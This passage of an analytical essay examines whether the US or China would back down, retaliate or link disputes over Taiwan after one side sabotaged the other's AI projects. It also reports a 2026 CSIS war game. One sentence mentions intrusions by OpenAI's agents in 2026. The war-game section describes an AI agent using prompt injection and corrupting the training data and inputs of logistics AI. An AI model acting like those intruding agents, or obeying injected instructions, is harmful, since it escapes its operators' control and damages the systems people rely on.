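Backing down might also leave the United States with most of what it wants. If neither country dominates the other, Americans remain rich, independent and safe from conquest. That makes conceding fairly attractive, which lowers the critical risk. But this appeal depends on China slowing down too. Delaney thinks a China worried enough about superintelligence to attack would probably accept limits on its own work, but the United States would probably escalate if China raced ahead while sabotaging American laboratories. His 60 per cent estimate therefore depends on China's AI policy as well as on American resolve.

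The president could present the concession as caution about safety. *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, a 2012 paper by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, found in an experiment that Americans punished a president much less for abandoning a threat if he said new information had changed his mind. Many voters would be receptive. In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, 64 per cent of American adults said that developers should wait until superhuman AI was proven safe, or never build it. After the intrusions by OpenAI's agents in 2026, a president would have a real safety problem to cite. But the explanation would convince few people if it came two days after newspapers reported Chinese sabotage, so it works best while the attack is still secret.

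Party politics could prevent a concession even if the president wanted one. AI Frontiers describes countering China's AI ambitions as a rare point of agreement between Republicans and Democrats. Wildeford and Delaney expect opponents of a deal to call it, fairly or not, weakness and surrender to blackmail. President Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, as Rendall and colleagues note. They also point out that Washington has loosened its chip controls, allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 to China under certain conditions. This suggests that the government does not believe its own talk of an all-or-nothing race.

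Hawkish politics can sometimes make conciliation easier. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks found in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019) that Americans reacted better to conciliation when it came from a leader with a hawkish reputation. A president who has spent years denouncing China could therefore make a deal that would politically ruin a more conciliatory president. Wildeford and Delaney write that anti-war feeling might also push the United States into a settlement it would be wiser to refuse.

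A country targeted by sabotage would have less reason to back down if it could continue AI development underground or spread it over many sites. It would also have less reason to retaliate, because it would have lost less. Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy for surviving the transition to AGI, rather than winning or slowing the race, that depends on this kind of resilience. Resilience makes Delaney's third claim less likely, but it also makes the loss easier to accept. Resilience is expensive, though. Mueller warns in his chapter that the defender has to pay most of the cost before any attack, and that protecting some sites may achieve little if the saboteur can choose another.

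American officials might also think China was bluffing. Delaney mentions China's long history of "final warnings" that led to little. But in October 1950, Premier Zhou Enlai told India's ambassador that China would intervene in Korea if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. Washington discounted the warning, the troops crossed, and Chinese forces attacked them before the end of the month, even though the United States had nuclear weapons and China did not. Sabotage would be harder to dismiss than a warning, as long as the Americans knew who had done it and why.

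A public promise to retaliate would make backing down more humiliating, but a leader might still do it. Mueller observes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats over the past decade, and that leaders generally dislike rigid commitments. A precise promise may also encourage an attacker to do everything just short of what would trigger retaliation, while a vague one avoids this problem but is easier to abandon.

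A 60 per cent chance that Washington would slow down after a single covert attack seems too high. Staff at a laboratory that had lost eight months of work would be angry and short of time, and neither is a reason to give up. Washington would be more likely to slow down if China offered to do the same and there had been repeated attacks or a believable threat of missiles. But the public would also find the loss hardest to accept in those circumstances.

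### How each side's forecast affects the other

China is more likely to attack if it expects the United States to give way. Suppose China values an American concession at 10, subjugation at −50 and war at −190, on the same invented scale as before. American resistance might lead to war, and if it doesn't, China is no better off than if it had done nothing. The table gives the lowest chance of an American concession at which an attack would be worthwhile.

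| What China expects if it does nothing | 10% risk of war if the US resists | 50% risk of war if the US resists |
|---|---|---|
| Certain subjugation | 19% | 54% |
| An even chance of subjugation or a loss of a few months | 34% | 72% |

When subjugation is certain, an American concession improves China's position by 60 and war worsens it by 140. If American resistance carries a 50 per cent risk of war, it worsens China's position by 70 on average, so the attack is worthwhile if the chance of a concession is above 70/130, or 54 per cent.

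A Chinese government that shared Delaney's 60 per cent estimate would attack in three of the four cases. If an American promise to retaliate lowered that estimate to 40 per cent, China would attack only where resistance carried a low risk of war. So the promise would do more to prevent missile strikes than cyberattacks, unless it also convinced China that retaliation for a cyberattack would probably lead to war.

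Delaney can still multiply his estimates despite these links. He describes the claims as largely independent, but multiplying would be correct even if they weren't, because he estimates each on the assumption that the previous ones are true. The last estimate is difficult to make because it has to apply to the American governments that China would actually attack, and they may not be typical.

Suppose half of all possible American governments would back down 80 per cent of the time and the other half 40 per cent of the time, for an average of 60 per cent. If China can usually tell them apart, it might attack 90 per cent of the softer governments and 30 per cent of the tougher ones. It would still attack 60 per cent overall, but 70 per cent of the governments it attacked would back down, raising Delaney's final answer from 25 to 29 per cent. If China mistook each kind of government for the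 other, only half of those it attacked would back down, and the answer would fall to 21 per cent.

Delaney notes that if Washington thought China would attack and that it would then have to give way, its best choice might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. A serious crisis would therefore often mean that at least one side had misjudged the other. The Americans might have raced because they thought China was bluffing, or the Chinese might have attacked because they thought the Americans would back down. Both mistakes could happen at once, leaving both governments in a crisis they hadn't planned for.

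### Whether the threat of sabotage is believable

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected that MAIM gives a state little reason to stop its AI programme, because defying the threat leaves it no worse off than complying. A state that stops gives up the programme, while one that continues might succeed and at worst loses the programme to a rival's sabotage.

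Hendrycks and Khoja have a reasonable answer, which is to sabotage only projects that use especially dangerous methods, above all fully automated AI research. A laboratory could then give up those methods and continue its other work, so complying would set it back less than being attacked. For this to work, the saboteur must be able to tell fully automated research from the AI-assisted research that companies already do, because a state that stopped and was attacked anyway would have no reason to stop next time.

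Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also feared that the two countries would become almost paranoid about each other. Mazarr later quoted their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates these dangers, and that MAIM would reduce them through inspections and agreed limits. They are right that rivals would be suspicious even without a doctrine. But a public doctrine of sabotage would give each side another reason to expect an attack, and the inspections might come long after the threats, or never.

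Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the saboteur would carry out its threat. It could not be sure that an attack would work, and it might prefer the risk of American domination to that of nuclear war. Governments also regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms change with strategic reality, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. That is true, but the doctrine emerged only after two atomic bombings. Their point about cyberattacks is stronger. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, so neither would require a change in norms.

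Wildeford and Delaney worry that a state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that vague limits can still deter. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney similarly says that Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country ever would.

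The power grid is an awkward example for defenders of MAIM, because the vague threat in this case comes from the potential victim of a cyberattack. It's also hard to know whether fear of nuclear weapons has protected the grid, since no great power has had much reason to attack it in peacetime.

The victim's threat to retaliate in kind may also fail to deter a saboteur that is losing the AI race. Mueller compares such retaliation to an exchange in chess, in which the losing state might gladly give up its rook for its opponent's queen. If China is behind and each country wrecks the other's best project, China may gain more than it loses. The United States would then have to threaten something more valuable than Chinese AI, such as China's power grid or armed forces, and China might doubt that the United States would attack these over a training run. If the United States were the saboteur, China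 could retaliate in kind and do more damage than it had suffered.

Proponents of MAIM need a threat that is both believable and severe. Covert interference with a training run is a believable threat but may cause only a delay. Missile strikes are more severe, but a threat to launch them is hard to believe.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either might run a serious risk of war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the alternative was a rival with a decisive advantage. They think this is especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly.

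Kennedy's choice in that crisis illustrates the difference. He rejected an immediate air strike and ordered the navy to stop ships carrying weapons to Cuba, which left Khrushchev to decide whether to fight. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. If he meant it, he accepted more risk than the 30 per cent that a state expecting subjugation would accept in the earlier example, though he may have exaggerated afterwards.

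### How Chinese leaders see superintelligence

Delaney gives no probabilities for the case in which the United States is the saboteur. Beijing's response would depend partly on how much it thought it had lost. Official policy reflects the same gradual view of the competition that Mazarr reported among Chinese experts. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China's AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications, while warning of unprecedented risks. That August the government set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. A ruined training run would do little harm to these plans for spreading AI through the economy.

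Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence came almost entirely from people associated with the United States. Some of them may believe it, and others may be exaggerating the threat because they want less regulation.

Public statements are limited evidence, since a government in a secret race would have good reason to talk about using AI in factories and hospitals. Some Chinese companies are also openly ambitious. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, described AGI as only a starting point and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Xi may not share his views, but an attack on a company like Alibaba would hit people who believed their work was enormously important and who could tell the government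 so.

If Chinese leaders do regard the loss as a setback to one company, they have little reason to risk a war over it. But American sabotage might change their minds. A sceptical Politburo would wonder why Washington had taken such a risk to delay a Chinese model by a few months, and the most obvious explanation would be that the Americans thought advanced AI could decide which country dominated the other. The attack could persuade Beijing to take the race more seriously and develop AI more recklessly, as Patell and Guest fear states will do when trying to keep pace with the United States.

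### What Chinese writing on crises suggests

Chinese specialists often trace their country's approach to crises to principles that Mao set out in 1940, during the war with Japan: fight on just grounds, to our advantage and with restraint. Mao explained that the Communists should not attack unless attacked, but should certainly counter-attack if they were. They should fight only when sure of winning, and stop once they had repelled the attack. Applied to AI sabotage, these principles favour a limited response at a time of China's choosing over inaction or a long exchange of attacks.

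Alastair Iain Johnston found in *The Evolution of Interstate Security Crisis-Management Theory and Practice in China* (2016) that Chinese specialists had adopted many of the same ideas as their Western counterparts, such as keeping aims limited and communicating clearly. But Chinese military writing also stresses seizing the initiative early. These approaches could conflict after an attack on a laboratory, because Chinese diplomats would want time to find out what Washington intended, while officers might want to use their access to American networks before the Americans found it.

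Chinese strategists may also underestimate the danger of a limited response. For *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), Fiona Cunningham and M. Taylor Fravel studied Chinese texts and interviewed Chinese experts, who doubted anyone could control a nuclear war once it began but were fairly confident that a conventional war with the United States would not become nuclear. This confidence could make Beijing more willing to retaliate with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. The United States might not share that confidence, particularly if the retaliation affected its systems that warn of nuclear attack.

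In *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025), Cunningham argues that China has looked to cyberattacks, anti-satellite weapons and precise conventional missiles for leverage so that it doesn't have to threaten to use nuclear weapons first. If one of its AI training runs were sabotaged, China might respond with one of these, and a cyberattack would be by far the easiest to keep proportionate.

### How Beijing has responded to American actions

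On 7 May 1999, during the war over Kosovo, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had used a faulty map, an explanation many Chinese did not believe. Beijing suspended military contacts and talks on arms control and human rights, and let crowds throw stones at the American embassy. It did not retaliate with force, and it accepted compensation. In November the two governments agreed on terms for China to join the World Trade Organization.

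In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American aircraft made an emergency landing on the island. China held the aircraft's 24 crew members for 11 days and released them after Washington said it was "very sorry" for the death and for landing without permission. In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), Jessica Chen Weiss argues that Beijing allowed protests in 1999 to show its resolve and prevented them in 2001 because it wanted room to compromise.

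China has reacted more mildly to alleged cyberattacks. In April 2025 police in Harbin accused three alleged agents of the US National Security Agency of hacking the Asian Winter Games and offered rewards for them. That October, China's Ministry of State Security accused the same agency of a long campaign against the centre that keeps the country's official time. China did not visibly retaliate, although it may have done so in secret. Washington could reasonably conclude that Beijing would tolerate another intrusion, as long as it looked like espionage and caused little damage.

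Economic pressure has produced a much stronger response. In late September 2025 the United States extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists. Ten days later China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. By early November both governments had agreed to suspend their measures for a year. Chinese leaders may have learned that they can make Washington back down without using force. If China lost a major AI project to American sabotage, limiting rare earths would be an obvious way to retaliate and far safer than a missile strike.

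All of these cases are less serious than a deliberate attack on an important AI project. China was also much weaker in 1999 and 2001, when it had few ways to hurt the United States without hurting itself more. Its restraint then is useful evidence that public anger need not force the government to fight, but it is a weaker guide to what a stronger China would choose.

### Whether the Chinese government could afford to do nothing

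Xi does not have to win an election, but the Communist Party claims to have ended a century of foreign humiliation, and ignoring an American attack would fit badly with that claim. In survey experiments that Weiss and Allan Dafoe reported in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened force. But they approved of vague tough talk even when no action followed, and of restraint when the government said it would lead to success later.

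Beijing could therefore denounce the sabotage, promise that China would never yield, and do very little. In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Kai Quek and Johnston found other ways Chinese leaders could make a retreat more acceptable to the public, including appeals to China's peaceful identity and mediation by the United Nations. Both studies were about territorial disputes, which involve older loyalties than a technology company does, so restraint over AI might be easier still. Anonymous surveys cannot show how Xi's rivals inside the Party would react, and he may care more about their reaction than the public's.

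Beijing would find it much harder to give up AI development at American insistence than to absorb the damage from sabotage. It has made technological self-reliance a national goal, and a foreign government that sabotaged Chinese laboratories and then demanded limits on them would seem to confirm the need for it. If Washington wanted only a delay, it might well get one quietly. To get China to slow down permanently, Washington would probably have to slow down too and let Beijing announce the arrangement as an agreement between equals.

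Beijing would be most likely to tolerate a secret cyberattack that killed nobody, damaged a commercial model and came without a public demand. It would be much less likely to do so if the attack killed researchers in China, destroyed chips that American export controls prevented it from replacing, or reached systems the armed forces relied on. Mueller describes China's AI industry as more centrally controlled than America's. An American president can call an attack on a private laboratory a crime against a company, but Chinese leaders may find it harder to avoid treating an attack on a project they direct as an attack on the state.

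## How a dispute over Taiwan changes the crisis

Chinese leaders would find it harder to treat American sabotage as a blow to one company if it came while their ships were circling Taiwan, and American leaders would have the same difficulty with Chinese sabotage. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate to war. A dispute over the island could also lead a government to retaliate for damage it would have accepted in calmer times.

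### The island and its chips

China claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people, as its own territory. The losing side in the Chinese Civil War retreated there in 1949, and every Chinese leader since has vowed to bring the island under Beijing's control. The United States has no formal relations with Taiwan, but a 1979 law commits it to providing defensive weapons. The US government avoids saying whether it would fight for the island.

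Taiwan also makes the chips that frontier AI depends on. American firms such as Nvidia design nearly all of the most powerful ones, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them. In 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that Taiwan had 69 per cent of the world's capacity for advanced logic chips in 2022 and South Korea had the rest. They expected Taiwan's share to fall to 47 per cent by 2032 and America's to reach 28 per cent. Taiwan makes an even larger share of AI chips, virtually all of them according to *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025).

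TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in early 2025. But those chips still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, which joins an AI processor to its memory. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to gain any real independence from Taiwanese chipmaking before 2030. Messingschlager recounts that in January 2026 Washington and Taipei agreed on $250 billion of Taiwanese investment in the United States and another $250 billion in credit guarantees to speed up the move of chipmaking there.

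Around 2000 the journalist Craig Addison popularised the idea that Taiwan's chip factories form a "silicon shield". He argued that China would hesitate to attack an island whose chips it needed, and that the United States would have a strong reason to defend it.

### Whether Beijing would attack to cut off the chips

According to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, American export controls are weakening the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry. If China can't buy the best Taiwanese chips, it loses less when the supply is cut off, while the United States would lose the basis of its lead in AI. Chinese leaders who feared that lead was about to become permanent could take Taiwan and even the AI contest in one operation. They would also have a reason to act soon, because a cut-off will hurt the United States less once TSMC's American plants can operate independently. China would then be a declining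 state in Powell's sense, because its leverage would shrink every year.

Beijing could shut down Taiwan's factories without bombing them, because a blockade could cut off their electricity. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and keeps less than two weeks' supply of natural gas. Chinese coastguard ships could also inspect cargoes as if they were enforcing customs rules. Messingschlager notes that calling such an operation law enforcement would leave Washington and Taipei to decide whether to escalate.

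A threat to destroy Taiwan's chip factories wouldn't deter a Chinese government that mainly wanted to deprive the Americans of chips, because destroying the factories would serve that aim. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed such a threat in *Broken Nest* (2021). Taiwan would threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, so that China would gain nothing by capturing them.

A blockade would erode the American lead in computing power slowly, because it would stop new chips from arriving while the ones already in American data centres kept running. Suppose American companies have 100 units of computing power and double it every year, while Chinese companies have 15 and grow by 50% a year. Over two years, the American advantage would normally grow from about seven to one to about twelve to one. If a blockade stopped all American growth while Chinese growth continued, the advantage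 would instead shrink to about three to one. This invented example overstates the blockade's effect, since factories in Arizona and South Korea would still make some chips and Chinese companies would lose supplies too.

Even if Beijing feared that automated AI research would give the United States a decisive advantage, a blockade of Taiwan would be a poor response. If Beijing expected that advantage within months, the chips already installed might be enough to produce it, and a blockade would come too late. If it expected the advantage in ten years, a blockade could make a large difference, but China would also have time to improve its own chips.

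A blockade would also be very expensive. *The Next Taiwan Crisis Won't Be Like the Last*, by Stares and Sacks, cites an estimate that a war over Taiwan would reduce world output by up to $10 trillion, or 10 per cent. China depends heavily on trade, and its factories still buy large numbers of less advanced Taiwanese chips that American controls don't cover. A government whose only aim was to slow American AI would therefore try sabotage long before a blockade.

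Powers-Riggs and Bresnick accept several of these objections. They expect politics to matter most in Beijing's decision, and they note that Xi has reason to worry about China's economy and the readiness of its armed forces. He has told them to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027, but American intelligence agencies judged in 2026 that China did not plan to invade in 2027, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*. Fear of falling behind in AI is most likely to matter as an extra reason when Beijing is already close to using force over something else, such as a Taiwanese move towards formal independence.

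Dependence on Taiwan's chips restrains Washington and Beijing most when both are buying them. Selling China Nvidia processors, which TSMC makes, gives Beijing a reason to keep TSMC's factories open, and each new restriction weakens that reason. Washington therefore can't deny China the chips and still expect China's dependence on them to protect Taiwan as fully. Even full dependence wouldn't guarantee peace, since Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

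The chips also affect how hard the United States might fight. Porter and Mazarr, in *Countering China's Adventurism over Taiwan*, argued during the Biden administration that the island mattered far more to Beijing than to Washington, and that Chinese leaders would assume they could outlast the Americans. AI has since given Washington more to lose. That might help deter China, but it also makes it harder to tell which side is more resolute, and Powell expects crises to arise when that is unclear. If TSMC's American plants grow as planned, Washington may again have far less at stake than Beijing.

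### Data centres in a wider war

Delaney notes that fighting over Taiwan would make a Chinese missile strike on an American data centre less extraordinary, since by then the two sides would be sinking each other's ships and bombing each other's bases. Similarly, Iran's drones hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf only after the United States had started bombing Iran.

An attacker would care about how much a strike added to the risk of nuclear war. Suppose a strike in peacetime would raise that risk from almost zero to 10 per cent. If a war over Taiwan already carried a 10 per cent risk and the same strike raised it to 13 per cent, the strike would add only 3 points. A Chinese government willing to accept at most 5 points of added risk would hold back in peacetime but might attack during the war.

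The added danger could also be larger in wartime. American officers who saw long-range missiles launched from China would have more reason to fear nuclear warheads during a war than in peacetime. A cyberattack would not cause the same immediate alarm. War over Taiwan would therefore probably make governments more willing to hack data centres, but its effect on their willingness to bomb them is less certain.

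Great powers have also kept some limited wars away from valuable territory. During the Korean War, American commanders did not bomb Chinese airfields in Manchuria, and Communist aircraft did not attack American bases in Japan. A similar understanding over Taiwan might protect both homelands, including their data centres, but it would be hard to maintain if the United States had to hit missile launchers on the Chinese mainland to defend the island.

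China might have better uses for its missiles than striking American data centres. Hitting an air base in Okinawa would ground aircraft that could defend Taiwan, while wrecking a training cluster in Ohio would not stop an American submarine in the Taiwan Strait. That would change in a long war, and Stares and Sacks warn against assuming that a war over Taiwan would end in weeks. If AI were designing weapons and planning operations a year into the fighting, each side's largest data centres would be obvious military targets.

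### Sabotage mistaken for the start of an invasion

American officials expect a Chinese attack on Taiwan to begin partly with the disruption of infrastructure inside the United States. In 2023 Microsoft disclosed that a Chinese state hacking group, which it called Volt Typhoon, had broken into American critical infrastructure. In February 2024 American agencies said the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. Defense One reports that officials believe the group is preparing to disrupt communications, energy, transport and water systems during a conflict. The hackers stayed in the network of one victim, a small electricity company in Massachusetts, for more than 300 days.

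China denies responsibility for the intrusions. But in April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had linked them, in ambiguous terms, to American support for Taiwan. If the American delegation understood the remarks correctly, Beijing was already using its access to infrastructure to warn the United States about Taiwan.

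AI data centres rely on the same power and communications. If the electricity failed at a large site in Virginia while Chinese ships surrounded Taiwan, engineers might trace the fault to Volt Typhoon within a day. They still wouldn't know whether the hackers meant to stop a training run or a cloud service that the armed forces used.

Suppose that such sabotage is 20 times as likely in the week before an attack on Taiwan as in any other week. In a quiet year, officials might put the chance of an attack next week at 0.1 per cent, and the sabotage would raise their estimate to about 2 per cent. If Chinese ships were already around the island and officials put the chance at 10 per cent, the same sabotage would raise it to 69 per cent. Officials would then also be quicker to assume that China was responsible.

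Washington would then take precautions that could make matters worse. Stares and Sacks explain that Chinese missiles now threaten American bases in the region so seriously that commanders would want to protect their forces at the first sign of danger, before the president had decided whether to fight. Chinese planners would almost certainly see this as preparation to intervene and might strike first, so sabotage meant only to delay a model could start a war.

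Beijing could make a similar mistake. If a major Chinese AI project failed while American carriers were approaching Taiwan, Chinese officers might conclude that their own command networks were next. Stares and Sacks think a government that considers war inevitable might launch massive cyberattacks early, or strike well beyond the island, to gain an advantage.

Neither side would get much warning. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the region, has warned that Chinese ships and aircraft now operate around Taiwan so routinely that an exercise could hide preparations for an attack. Washington is also 12 or 13 hours behind Taipei, so if a crisis began in the morning in Taiwan, American officials would learn of it in the evening and have to work through the night.

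Corrupting an AI training run would be an odd way to begin an invasion of Taiwan because it would not delay any troopships, and analysts with a day to think should notice that. They are much more likely to mistake sabotage for the start of an invasion when it damages power, communications or a data centre that the armed forces share. A careful saboteur would also wait for a calmer time, but malicious code planted months earlier might activate during a crisis over Taiwan, after the saboteur had lost the access needed to cancel it.

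### The Red Kraken exercise

On 21 July 2026 CSIS tested how China might use cyberattacks in a Taiwan crisis. Members of two House committees, including the Republican Michael McCaul and the Democrat Shri Thanedar, played the American government. An AI agent called Red Kraken, trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played China. The scenario is set in the summer of 2027, when a huge Chinese exercise effectively quarantines Taiwan. American officials can't tell whether China is applying pressure, starting a blockade or preparing to invade.

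Each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten attack surfaces. Five were traditional transport targets: ports, maritime awareness, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five were credential targeting, misinformation, sensor manipulation, software that optimises logistics, and prompt injection, which tricks an AI system into following malicious instructions.

| Move | American defence | Red Kraken's attack |
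|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spread across transport and AI systems | West Coast ports, causing disruption of roughly three to five days while rail and aviation kept running |
| 2 | Major transport sites, with key commercial services exposed | Ports again, along with logistics software and the IT services that connect shippers, terminals and government customers |
| 3 | Still spread widely | Undefended AI logistics software, including its training data, inputs and human approval steps |

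A few days' delay can matter a lot when troops and ammunition have to reach a port on time, and congestion at a few terminals can spread to trucking and railways. CSIS therefore measured Red Kraken's success more by the time it gained for China than by permanent damage. The agent also learned from each defence its opponents chose what they had left exposed. By the third move it was corrupting the information Americans would use to make decisions. That resembles AI sabotage, but the models it attacked were used to forecast demand and schedule cargo.

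The exercise tested attacks on logistics, and none of its ten targets was an AI laboratory, so Red Kraken's preference for ports is no evidence that Beijing would leave laboratories alone. The exercise was also a single game against an agent that had learned from past operations, and those operations may be a poor guide to what China would do in its first war with the United States.

The exercise suggests that Chinese hackers would have other targets that week, such as ports. If Beijing needed American forces to arrive late, delaying a port by three days could be worth more than delaying AI research by three months. An American cabinet dealing with blocked ports and a quarantined island might likewise accept damage to an AI model simply because it had more urgent problems.

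### Trading restraint on AI for concessions on Taiwan

Issue linkage means tying the settlement of one dispute to concessions in another, and it can help when the two governments care most about different things. Suppose China has sabotaged an American AI project and wants Washington to cancel an arms sale to Taiwan. If Washington cancelled the sale, Beijing would gain 6 and Washington would lose 3. If Beijing ended the sabotage, Washington would gain 5 and Beijing would lose 2. Neither government would concede for nothing, but if they trade concessions, the United States gains a net 2 and China a net 4.

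Kennedy and Khrushchev made such an exchange in 1962, when the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba and Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. The secrecy spared Kennedy an accusation that he had sold out an ally, and the missiles in Turkey were nearly obsolete.

A stalled American arms package is an obvious candidate for an exchange over Taiwan. According to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026), Congress approved the $14 billion package of missiles, anti-drone weapons and air defences in January 2026, but the White House held it up. Trump has said the deal could serve as a "negotiating chip" with Beijing. Messingschlager considers a single grand bargain less likely than a series of small ones, in which China applies limited pressure and gets a delay or some American restraint in return. Sabotage of an AI project could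 be one form of that pressure.

If the United States cancelled an arms sale to Taiwan in exchange for an end to Chinese sabotage, it would reward China for stopping something it had no right to do. China would then have a reason to start another attack when the next sale came up. China's promise would also be harder to verify than the American one. China could easily see whether the weapons had arrived in Taiwan, but the United States might not know for months whether Chinese hackers had really left American laboratories.

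Taiwan's government would have no part in the negotiations, and many in Congress would be furious. In 1982 President Reagan assured Taipei that the United States had not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales. A president could break that assurance, but would struggle to hide the cancellation of a sale that Congress had already approved.

Concessions over Taiwan would also probably come only from the United States. Beijing might accept one, but it wouldn't give up its claim to the island in return for chips. If the United States were the saboteur, China might demand a concession over Taiwan as compensation, and Washington would have to decide whether delaying a Chinese model had been worth that.

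Either government can also link the two disputes by threatening to retaliate over Taiwan. Washington could respond to Chinese sabotage by releasing the arms package, which would be visible, would kill nobody and needs only the president's approval. Beijing could respond to American sabotage by inspecting ships bound for Taiwan. But such horizontal escalation moves the dispute from AI, where either government might accept a loss, to Taiwan, where Beijing would find a loss hardest to accept.

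### What Trump and Xi said about Taiwan in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and neither government announced an exchange of this kind. In Beijing in May, Xi warned that the two countries could "come into conflict" if Washington mishandled Taiwan. Trump said afterwards that he hadn't decided whether to approve the arms package (Blanchard and Lee, 2026, *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales*).

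Trump and Xi said little about Taiwan when they met at the White House in September. Chew (2026), in *Trump and Xi didn’t ‘talk much’ about Taiwan*, attributes this to American adherence to the one-China policy and the sensitivity of the subject. The White House summary of the talks left Taiwan out, while China's included it (Focus Taiwan, *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks*, 2026). The American ambassador in Beijing said American policy on Taiwan had not changed (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). A few days later, Taiwan's defence minister said American arms sales had not changed either, although a $14 billion package was still on hold (ABC News, *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged*, 2026).

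Much of the argument is over whether Washington should say that it opposes Taiwanese independence, as Beijing wants, or only that it does not support it, as it has long said. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence*, Taiwan's foreign ministry criticised Beijing's account of the September summit after Chinese officials had pressed for the stronger wording.

The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the United States "should do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations. Trump gave his usual reply. The White House had not yet issued an account when Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* appeared. Hindustan Times' *Xi warns US of major setbacks in ties* notes that the Chinese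 account did not mention arms sales, which Beijing has repeatedly demanded that Washington end. In the translation quoted by ABC News, Xi said the United States must "keep doing the right thing", which could mean he was satisfied while the arms package stayed on hold.

Xi also called for coordination to keep AI under human control, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for what Beijing calls "strategic stability". The presidents discussed AI and Taiwan within the same hour without publicly linking them. They may have reached a private understanding, as Washington and Moscow did in 1962. The stalled arms package is the most suggestive evidence of a link, but Trump's wish for a trade deal could explain it on its own. The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

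### Export controls and other disputes

Chip exports are a more natural thing to trade for restraint on AI. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from evading the controls by renting American chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the rule's expected effective date as 19 November, the day of the meeting.

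The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 would reach the limit. The largest AI clusters contain more than 100,000 chips. The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if a data centre later starts using them for such a customer. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

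After an act of Chinese sabotage, Washington could tighten these limits without killing anyone, and slowing Chinese AI would win back some of the lead the United States had lost. It could also offer to loosen them if the attacks stopped, but China would then gain both the delay it had caused and the chips it wanted. China could answer tighter limits by restricting rare earths, as it did in 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the trade truce between the two countries runs until 10 January 2027, so a sabotage crisis that winter would coincide with a decision about whether to extend it.

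| Dispute | How a government might link it to AI sabotage | How easily it could reverse the step |
|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | The US tightens or loosens its limits | Easily for future sales, but not for chips already delivered |
| Rare earths and tariffs | China restricts supplies, or the US raises tariffs | Fairly easily, though factories may lose months of work |
| Arms sales to Taiwan | The US releases or cancels a package | Easily until the weapons arrive |
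| South China Sea | China presses Philippine ships harder, or the US escorts them | With difficulty once anyone has died |

Trade measures are the safest of these because officials can adjust them gradually and drop them without lasting damage. The South China Sea is much more dangerous, since the United States has a treaty obligation to defend the Philippines. Stares and Sacks consider it the most plausible place outside the Taiwan Strait for a conflict to start and spread to Taiwan. During a clash with the Philippines, China might also seize Itu Aba or Pratas, lightly defended islands that Taiwan controls. Stares and Sacks think a fight with Japan over the Senkaku Islands is less likely, because those islands matter less to China.

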